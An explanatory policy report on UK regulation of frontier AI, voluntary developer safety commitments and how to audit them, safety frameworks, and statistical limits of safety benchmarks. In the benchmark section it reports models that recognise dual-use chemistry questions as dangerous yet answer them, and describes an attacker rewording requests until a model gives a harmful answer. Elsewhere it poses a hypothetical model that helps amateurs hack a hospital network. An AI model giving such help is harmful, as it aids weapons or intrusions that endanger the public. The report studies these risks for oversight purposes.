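Several laws already apply to AI because they apply to everyone. For example, the Equality Act still applies to a company that discriminates in hiring when it uses software to choose candidates.

| Law | Who enforces it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | The data protection regulator | Use of personal data, including in training; fines up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
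| Equality Act 2010 | Courts, tribunals and the Equality and Human Rights Commission | Discrimination by employers, service providers and public bodies |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Mainly illegal content, and content harmful to children, on services that let users share material or search; fines up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
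| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Mainly the Competition and Markets Authority | Misleading or unfair treatment of consumers; fines up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Sector laws, such as those on medical devices and finance | The regulator for each sector | Products and firms in that sector |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Police and prosecutors | Hacking, and supplying tools for it |

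The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the overall picture "patchy and confused". A single case shows where some of the holes are.

Suppose the imaginary Californian chatbot company has built a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. In the company's own tests, amateurs using the model broke into a copy of a hospital network in four out of ten attempts. The company plans to launch the model in Britain on Monday. Who, under UK law, could demand the test results or delay the launch?

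The data protection regulator has the most useful powers. It can serve an information notice, a formal demand for whatever it reasonably needs to enforce data protection law, and it can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, which might delay a launch. In 2023 it threatened Snap with an enforcement notice over the company's assessment of the privacy risks of its My AI chatbot, and Snap redid the assessment. But the regulator would have to connect its demand to personal data. It could ask whether a model repeats private details from its training data, but would find it much harder to explain why it needed the results of tests of the model's hacking ability.

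Ofcom can also demand information for its online safety work. The Online Safety Act may cover the chatbot, depending on features such as web search. Even if it does, the act deals mostly with what people see or share online, so it is poorly suited to attack code that a chatbot writes for one user in a private conversation.

The Competition and Markets Authority would have a case if the company told consumers that nobody could use the chatbot for hacking while its own tests showed the opposite. It could then demand the documents. If the company had advertised the chatbot as a good way to plan holidays and said nothing about hacking, the authority would have a much weaker case.

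The Computer Misuse Act comes closest to addressing the danger itself. It makes it a crime to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, and the company's test results might help prove what it believed. But prosecutors would have to prove that belief beyond reasonable doubt about a general-purpose product that most customers use for ordinary work. They would also normally act only after the company had supplied the model.

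Hospitals have legal duties to secure their systems and their patients' records, so if somebody does use the model to break into a real hospital, regulators may ask the hospital why it failed. The cyber bill would add to duties of this kind. Polo worries that new incident reporting rules might also apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services, and not to the AI companies.

So no regulator has clear power to obtain the hacking results before Monday or to delay the launch because of them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about frontier models generally, and lists missing powers over model access and deployment among ten gaps in Britain's framework. British officials might learn more from the risk summary that California requires large developers to publish.

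### AISI's legal position

AISI could ask the company for the model. Ministers set up the institute in 2023 without an act of Parliament, and the company has no legal duty to provide the model, answer questions about an incident, or wait for testing to finish. If AISI found that the model was good at hacking, it could suggest better safeguards and warn ministers, who would also lack the power to compel the company.

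In 2024 the Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that AISI had been unable to get some models for testing before release, according to Computer Weekly. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should name developers that did not submit their models. Such publicity is about the strongest sanction available against a company that has broken no law.

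In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, Infosecurity Magazine reports. By October AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British legal right of access would have solved only part of this problem. If the US government forbade an American company to share a model and the British government ordered it to, the company would probably obey the US government. Britain could still keep the model off its own market if it had a law that allowed this.

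Proposals to put AISI "on a statutory footing" can mean different things. The Labour government's earlier plan aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. Such a law could make AISI harder for a future government to close, and perhaps more independent of ministers, without requiring any company to cooperate.

The business committee wants Parliament to create powers of access and a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's report *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, this regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers answerable to Parliament would decide how much risk to accept. One practical argument for keeping the two bodies apart is that developers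 may speak more freely to scientists who cannot fine them. But developers will be less open if they expect the scientists to pass everything on, so a bill would need to specify what AISI must share with the regulator.

Under these proposals, if the chatbot company's model counted as high-risk, the company would have to support its safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators access before launch. The regulator could delay the launch. Someone would first have to decide whether four break-ins out of ten is too many, and the lack of any such threshold is the first gap the committee lists.

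### The case for waiting and the replies to it

Ministers mainly argue that the risks of AI depend on how people use it, and that specialist regulators know those uses best. This is convincing for a lending system or a medical device, but weaker for hacking, because the model has the dangerous ability before any bank or hospital buys it. The human rights committee adds that developers can pass liability on to the organizations that deploy their systems, even though these organizations often have fewer resources and know less about the risks. A hospital can check how its staff use a chatbot, for example, but cannot retrain the model.

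Narayan has also argued for building expertise before relying on law. In his October speech he recalled that the first laws protecting children in British mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them until 1833, when it created a factory inspectorate of four. It's a good point, and regulators told the human rights committee that powers alone would not be enough. But Parliament created those inspectors by statute and gave them a right to enter the mills. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no such right, so it depends on companies to invite it in.

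In the September update, Narayan gave a further reason for calm, saying that existing security practices and proper monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents, all of which began in testing or development. If he is right, some of the world's best-resourced developers did not take adequate precautions that they knew about or could have known about. AISI also had an incident, so public bodies do not always take them either. The developers' failure seems to support a binding minimum standard at least as well as it supports waiting. Narayan also told Parliament that the affected organizations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards, which makes it doubtful that a bill aimed mainly at potential victims would be enough.

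At the Labour conference, Narayan went further, arguing that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He said the country lacked the energy and data centers to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, as saying that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers can train on licensed material or their own. A developer that copies without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but has probably not committed a crime. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law also provides no protection against a dangerous model that someone has trained abroad and offers to British customers.

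Most frontier models come from abroad, which is probably the government's best reason for caution. Narayan told his October audience that openly distributed models made it impossible to be "an isolated island". The business committee agrees that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, and that open models are hard to control after release. It concludes that Britain needs both a treaty and a domestic law, and that ministers should not delay the law while they negotiate the treaty. A British regulator could stop a company from selling access to a dangerous model in Britain, though it could do little about copies already downloaded.

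Opinions also differ on how regulation would affect the economy. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that resilience did not require "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". The committee thinks that the lack of rules will slow the adoption of AI, because businesses will hesitate to use systems they do not trust. Drawing on OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but this doesn't establish that a safety law would help to bring about that growth.

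Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, has moved some way towards the critics. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the existing approach might not always be enough. On November 30 he told a committee of MPs that AI needed four principles: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent verification, and a focus on using AI for good. He said the verifiers might even work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

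Burnham's principles are meant for developers and other governments, whereas the 2023 principles were for British regulators. He hopes to turn his into an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

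## Checking whether companies kept their voluntary promises

Frontier developers have made three main sets of public promises to governments: eight commitments to the White House in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Nobody is responsible for checking the 2023 and 2024 promises, and under the 2026 accord each company hires its own auditor. Anyone else who wants to know whether a company kept a promise has to restate the promise as a yes-or-no question and look for the answer in documents.

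### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. In short, they promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another
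3. protect the weights of unreleased models
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognize them
6. publish what their models can and cannot do
7. research the risks that AI poses to society
8. help apply AI to large problems such as climate change and cancer

In the testing promise, the companies agreed to have independent experts test every major release within scope and to give "significant attention" to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; a model's ability to use tools and control physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and social harms such as bias. They did not specify how many experts would test each model, for how long, or what result would be bad enough to delay a release.

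The commitments also left some doubt about which models they covered. The July version's limit, "the current industry frontier", is ambiguous because the text named GPT-4 and several other models of the day only as examples. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers almost every leading model released since then. If it means the day of release, a company has not promised to test a new model that is only the second best in the world. The September version avoided the problem by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), written for the September group, the companies also recognized that their responsibilities differed depending on their part in developing AI, but they still signed essentially the same eight commitments.

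The Seoul commitments go further than the White House list on what should happen after a test. Sixteen organizations agreed to them on May 21, 2024, nine of which also committed to the White House list. The others included xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed more signatories by February 2025. According to the full text in the AI policy database AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organization would assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not bring a risk below its threshold. It would publish a safety framework covering all this by the next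 summit, in France.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the newest promise, a single page that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI, and Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) gives its subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company agreed to four steps:

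1. Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It would also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring and controls work, and to see that somebody fixes any problems.
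3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the company's teams and the outside auditor, and to make sure that problems get fixed.

In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) calls the accord voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, but they set no date for doing so.

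| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made to | The US government and the public | The British and South Korean governments, which announced it, and the public | President Trump, who also signed |
| Promise on testing | Internal and external red-teaming before major releases within scope | Risk assessment before deployment, against thresholds the company sets | Monitoring during training and deployment, and an outside assessment of whether the controls work |
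| What a bad result should lead to | Not specified | No development or deployment if the company cannot reduce the risk enough | The company fixes the problem |
| Check on compliance | None | None beyond the company's own public reporting | An auditor the company hires, reporting to its board |

The 2026 accord is stronger than its predecessors on who inspects a company. It is weaker than the Seoul text on what the company must do afterwards, because none of its four steps commits a signatory to hold back a dangerous model. The steps also do not require the company to publish its auditor's findings. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different examinations.

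Public promises can still have some legal effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, though someone would first have to establish that the company broke it. Arnold & Porter adds that such commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

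### Turning a promise into a yes-or-no question

Promises of access are among the easiest to check, because AISI's staff either can use an unreleased model or can't. Around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given AISI that access. A company could still answer that it had never promised access by April. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the problems with access, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul that day "speak for themselves".

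Most of the White House commitments are much vaguer. In a 2025 audit, Wang and colleagues checked them systematically by breaking the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each using words from the original text. They then judged whether each of 16 companies had met each indicator, which required $16 \times 30 = 480$ yes-or-no judgments.

Commitment seven shows how much work this takes. Its title concerns research on societal risks, and in one long sentence the companies promised in general terms to empower their trust and safety teams, support research on AI safety, improve privacy, protect children and manage the risks of AI proactively. Nobody could mark that sentence right or wrong as a whole. The researchers therefore asked four questions:

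- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of its products?
- Does it advance AI safety research?
- Does it take steps to advance privacy?
- Does it take steps to protect children?

They left out the last part of the sentence, about managing risks proactively, which is probably too broad to test. The remaining questions still needed criteria. A company earned the point for its trust and safety team only if it identified one and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, because they had built trust and safety checks into the process before launch and authorized their teams to act against malicious users.

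Anthropic got two of the four points, one for publishing safety research and one for reporting child sexual abuse material to the national center that collects such reports. The researchers found no relevant evidence on privacy, and none that Anthropic had empowered a trust and safety team. The company said that speeding up safety work was one of its main goals, but the researchers did not count this general statement of purpose as evidence.

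The researchers then read each company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and model documentation, and used an AI search tool to find anything they had missed. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%.

That sounds higher than it is, because people answering yes-or-no questions often agree by luck. If each scorer said yes about 53% of the time, which is roughly the share of points in the final results, luck alone would produce agreement on about half the pairs: $0.53^2 + 0.47^2 \approx 0.50$. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by luck:

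$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \approx \frac{0.756 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} \approx 0.51$$

On that estimate, the scorers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. The whole team discussed the other 117 pairs and settled on a score for each. The wording of the commitments was a major cause of the disagreements, so an honest company employee and an honest regulator would probably have disagreed about many of the same points.

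### What the audit found

Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple did worst with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%. The promises may not have caused either gap. The forum's six members are among the largest developers and presumably have more staff to run tests and write reports. The researchers suspect that the promises suited the early signatories' business better.

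The separate indicators are more useful than the overall scores to someone worried about dangerous models. Every company had published information about its model's capabilities, which helps sell the model, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published the results of safety evaluations. Seven companies had documented red-teaming by their own staff that met the researchers' criteria, and eight had documented red-teaming by outsiders. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area on the list.

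The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's summary gives an average score of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but its results section gives an average of 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which scores zero in the summary and three out of three in the detailed tables. Counting Palantir's three points raises the total from eight to 11 of the 48 available and leaves ten companies at zero. The average is low either way, and Meta and Nvidia score zero in both versions.

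The commitment to mark AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92.2%, but this was inflated because companies that made no audio or image models automatically received all four points. Anthropic was one of these companies, and without those points its overall score would be 20 out of 26, or 77%, instead of 80%. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

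### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence from the company itself. It does not prove that the company broke its promise. The researchers used only what companies had deliberately published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Except for commitment six, on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof of what they did.

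Adobe, for example, red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it did not make clear which risks it had covered. Amazon published its red-teaming methods but not the results, so it earned the point for internal red-teaming but not the one for reporting on adversarial tests. Some companies may also have good reasons to say little about how they guard their model weights, since the details could help a thief. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so it must be possible to publish something useful without revealing such details.

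The researchers gave credit for constructive steps and did not subtract any for contradictory ones, so a point does not prove good conduct. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two organizations that fight child abuse, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of that abuse. A company that writes a lot about its safety work can also outscore one that does more but publishes less.

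Asking the companies directly does not settle whether they kept their promises. On the first anniversary of the commitments, journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories about their progress for MIT Technology Review, and six replied, according to Wang and colleagues. She found some progress on red-teaming and watermarks, and less on information sharing and public reporting. Companies also tend to judge their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have kept the promise to share information by releasing material about its models publicly, but Wang and colleagues wanted evidence of sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its program of rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

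The scores are also out of date. They describe the companies' flagship models at the end of 2024, so someone choosing a model in December 2026 cannot use them to judge its developer today. Repeating the audit should be easier than doing it the first time, because the researchers published their search scripts and the justification for every score. A repeat should also record what each company did before signing, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a company that tests its models is acting on its promise or continuing what it already did.

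### Checking the 2026 accord

The researchers recommended that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, be tailored to the companies that sign them, and let the public verify the results, for instance through a report six months later. By these standards, the September 2026 text was hardly an improvement. A promise of "robust" controls that work "as intended" is difficult to check when the company decides what the controls are meant to do.

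On December 3, officials and the companies made parts of the accord easier to check by setting deadlines. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and to "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The White House listed SpaceX among the companies present, whereas the September reports had named xAI.

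With dates attached, the method that worked for the 2023 commitments becomes fairly simple. Suppose a hospital is deciding in February 2027 whether to buy access to a signatory's model. It could ask the following:

| Question for the company | Evidence that would justify a yes |
|---|---|
| Did you hire an external auditor by December 31? | The auditor's name, the date of the contract and what it covers |
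| Is the auditor independent? | Who pays it, what else it sells to the company, and who can dismiss it |
| Did you have minimum standards in place by January 31? | The standards themselves, or a summary detailed enough to reveal a failure |
| Did the board committee meet? | The date, the members and whether any of them work for the company |
| Has the auditor found that the controls work? | The auditor's own conclusion, with the tests behind it |

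A company can truthfully answer yes to the first four questions before its auditor has tested anything. Hiring an auditor by December is not evidence that the model is safe in February. The last question is about the safety controls themselves, and the companies announced no deadline for answering it. They may refuse to answer any of these questions, but a refusal is useful information for a buyer who can buy from another company.

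### How a safety framework turns a test into a decision

The Seoul commitments required each organization to publish a safety framework, which is usually the most detailed promise a developer makes. A framework's value depends mostly on whether four parts work together: a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard and a revision clause.

The imaginary chatbot company's promise to hold back any model that gives an amateur "real help" in making a pathogen is too loose to apply. A better framework might contain the following:

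- *Threshold.* The chatbot at least doubles an amateur's chance of completing a key laboratory step.
- *Test.* Twenty amateurs attempt a harmless version of the step with the chatbot and an internet connection, while another 20 have only the internet.
- *Safeguard.* If the model crosses the threshold, the company does not release it until outside testers have failed for two weeks to get past its filters.
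- *Revision.* The company can change any of this, but it publishes the change and its reasons.

Suppose that six amateurs succeed with the chatbot and three without it. Their success rates are 30% and 15%, so the model has exactly reached the threshold. But the groups are small. If the chatbot made no difference, and nine of the 40 people were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least six of them in the chatbot group about 23% of the time. A commercial team eager to launch could therefore dismiss as noise a result that a cautious team might count as a doubling. A good framework specifies how to handle a doubtful result before anyone sees the numbers, for example by treating it as crossing the threshold or by requiring a larger trial before release.

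In the Seoul text, companies agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable risks, and check how well their safeguards work. They also accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input only "as appropriate", and assesses for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. A company could therefore set a threshold that no model is likely to reach and still keep its pledge not to deploy a dangerous model.

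The signatories also agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking whether a company follows its framework. A company that involves no outsiders could meet this commitment by saying so.

The revision clause affects every other part of the Seoul commitments. Under it, organizations' approaches "may evolve in the future" if they disclose this and publicly give their reasons. Some flexibility is sensible, because a developer that learns its virology test is useless should replace it, and a framework that nobody could amend would soon go out of date. But the clause also lets a company relax a safeguard shortly before it would have become expensive. California's publication rule at least lets outsiders compare the old text with the new.

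### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was one of the earliest safety frameworks. It required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind those capabilities. That pledge was among the industry's most valuable promises to outsiders because it committed the company to a costly action rather than just more reporting.

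Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer promises to pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It now relies more on published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe than if nobody had stopped. The company also said that government regulation was moving slowly and that it was hard to tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, much as in the trial with 40 amateurs.

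Critics reply that the pledge mattered most in a close race. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without losing much, so a promise limited to that case requires relatively little of it. If several developers each agree to stop only when well ahead, and none of them is, none will stop, however dangerous the models become.

Anthropic has a point about the limits of what one company can achieve alone, because a pause by one of six leading developers would not have stopped the other five. But that is also a strong argument for a rule that applies to all six, and it suggests that a single company's promise to pause is poor evidence of what it will do. Anyone who cited the pause pledge in 2025 as a reason to trust Anthropic's future models would have had to withdraw that reason a year later, although Anthropic broke no law by changing its mind.

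It is harder to settle whether the change fits the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed. Their pledge not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. But the clause on revision covers the organizations' approaches to every numbered paragraph, including the one that contains the pledge. A company that publishes its new approach and its reasons can therefore claim to have followed the procedure. A critic can answer that revising an approach to a goal is different from giving up the goal, and nobody has the authority to decide between them.

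Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

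OpenAI's clause is somewhat easier to check than Anthropic's because it depends on a rival's release, which outsiders can see, and OpenAI promises to announce any change. Anthropic's clause depends on how far ahead the company is, which outsiders can only estimate because they cannot see what its rivals have yet to release. Even under its own clause, OpenAI still judges for itself whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether lowering its own would add to the danger. The clause could also lead developers to weaken their safeguards one after another. If one released a poorly protected model, a second could relax its safeguards while staying slightly stricter, and a third could cite the second to justify doing the same.

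Anyone relying on a company's framework should keep a dated copy and note which versions were in force when the company tested and released the model. A company that tested a model under one version and released it under a weaker one may have kept every promise in the version now on its website but broken some in the earlier one.

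## Judging a benchmark score offered as evidence of safety

A company that wants to show its model is safe often starts with a benchmark score. The inference from "the model scored 67%" to "the model is safe enough to release" is usually the weakest step in the argument.

### From a set of questions to a claim about safety

In October 2026 Scale AI, an American company that sells training data and tests for AI models, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it was the first product of Scale's research agreement with CAISSI and that the government chose the subject. Scale's announcement, *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), says chemistry experts wrote the 600 questions and PhD-level reviewers checked them. The questions are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help an honest researcher or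 someone making a poison. Scale tested more than 30 models, which got about 50% right on average, and the best got about 67%.

Suppose the imaginary chatbot company reports that its new model scored 50% on DualChem and concludes that the model cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon. The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- *The questions represent the danger.* DualChem covers topics such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Someone making a weapon also has to get the ingredients and handle them without dying, which no written question tests.
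- *The model showed what it can do.* A filter, a clumsy prompt or a limit on thinking time could have lowered its score.
- *The marking was right.* A mistake in the answer key turns a correct answer into a wrong one.
- *The score predicts what a user could do.* A model that is right half the time might be useless to an amateur who can't tell which half, and very useful to a chemist who can.

It also helps to work out whether an error would make the model look more or less safe. DualChem's accuracy score measures the ability to help, so a high score indicates greater risk, and anything that lowers the score makes the model look safer than it is. On a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a high score indicates lower risk, so errors that lower the score make the model look less safe than it is.

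Scale gathered some evidence on the last assumption. It gave chemistry questions to people with bachelor's degrees in the subject, who got about 32% right on their own and about 48% with a model's help. This test is closer to real misuse than a model answering alone, but the participants still only answered questions and did not make anything. Sehwag also told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain, and chemistry graduates are not really novices. The strength of the 16-point rise as evidence also depends on how many people took part and how Scale assigned them to the two conditions.

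Sehwag was most surprised that models often recognized a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. She had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low. A company that offers its model's ability to spot dangerous requests as a safeguard would therefore have to show that the model also handles them safely.

It's less clear how many of those answers were mistakes, because Scale deliberately chose ambiguous questions, and a student asking about a failed experiment should get an answer. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of help with hacking, shows one way around this problem. It takes 430 software vulnerabilities and splits the work on each into analyzing the flaw, demonstrating it and building a working attack. It then scores how much of the remaining effort toward misuse each response removes. A tester can check whether a model becomes more cautious as requests get closer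 to a usable attack, without choosing one correct refusal rate. The researchers found that current models were not sensitive enough to how close a request was.

Scale sells tests, so it has a commercial interest in its finding that existing tests miss something important. Its announcement recommends independent assessments to policymakers and procurement teams, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. The numbers may still be right, and government experts helped set the scope of the questions. But Scale keeps the questions private, so most outsiders can't check them. A good remedy would be for someone with access and nothing to sell, perhaps at CAISSI, to re-mark a sample of the answers.

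### How far chance can move a score

The 600 questions are a sample of all the questions that the chemists could have written, and a different 600 would have produced a slightly different score. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{600}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 percentage points. A score of 67% is therefore consistent with a true score, over all questions of the same kind, of about 63% to 71%.

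The formula fails when the count is zero, which is the result a company most wants to report. Suppose testers send a model 600 dangerous requests and get no harmful answers. The formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model were certain never to fail. A better method is to find the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced a clean result. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 600 safe answers in a row is $(1-p)^{600}$. Setting this to 5% gives

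$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/600} \approx 0.005$$

A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 200 would pass a test of 600 such requests without a failure about 5% of the time. If the public sends it 100,000 such requests a month, it will give about 500 harmful answers. When a test of any size finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence. A company that wanted to rule out a rate above one in 10,000 would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

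Both calculations treat the questions as independent, but often they aren't, because testers write one scenario and reword it. Suppose the 600 questions are 100 scenarios in six wordings each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. Statisticians divide the sample size by $1 + (6-1) \times 0.5 = 3.5$, which leaves the equivalent of about 171 independent questions. The margin of error on the 67% score grows from 3.8 points to about 7.

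Neither figure holds if the test questions don't resemble real use. Ordinary users might ask much milder questions, which would make the true rate of harm lower. But a determined attacker will keep rewording a request until something works. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, he has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 200 attempts. The company could therefore truthfully report a 0.5% failure rate for a model that a patient person can usually break.

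Comparisons between models need the same care, because a small difference in scores may be due to chance. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit on 99 medicinal chemistry problems and GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3%, a difference worth slightly more than one problem. On a right-or-wrong test of that size, each score would have a margin of error of about 7 points, although partial credit changes the exact figure. The older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

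When two models answer the same questions, comparing their results question by question is more informative than comparing the margins of error on their separate scores. Suppose one model gets 67% of 600 questions right and another gets 64%. If there are only 60 questions that just one model gets right, 39 by the higher-scoring model and 21 by the other, the margin of error on the 3-point gap is about 2.5 points and the lead is probably real. If there are 200 such questions, split 109 to 91, the margin is about 4.6 points and the lead could easily be luck. The headline scores are the same in both cases, so outsiders can tell them apart only if the company publishes its results for each question.

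### What reviewers found in 445 benchmark papers

Researchers who introduce benchmarks rarely do this arithmetic. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found that only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The team, which included AISI researchers, was studying construct validity, or how well benchmarks measure what their makers say they measure.

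The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Searching their titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark, or substantially changed an old one, and reported how language models did on it.

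One expert coded each paper, recording how it defined the quality being tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims. A second expert also coded 46 of the papers, chosen at random. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, close to the estimate for the two scorers who checked the White House promises. Individual percentages from the review are therefore somewhat uncertain, but a figure as low as 16% would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

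Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested qualities, which have several possible meanings or no clear one. The reviewers give harmlessness as one example. Of the papers that gave definitions, 61.2% described a quality with several parts, and a single total can hide a weak part. For example, Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar como* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's medicinal chemistry test, GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecules but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting their properties.

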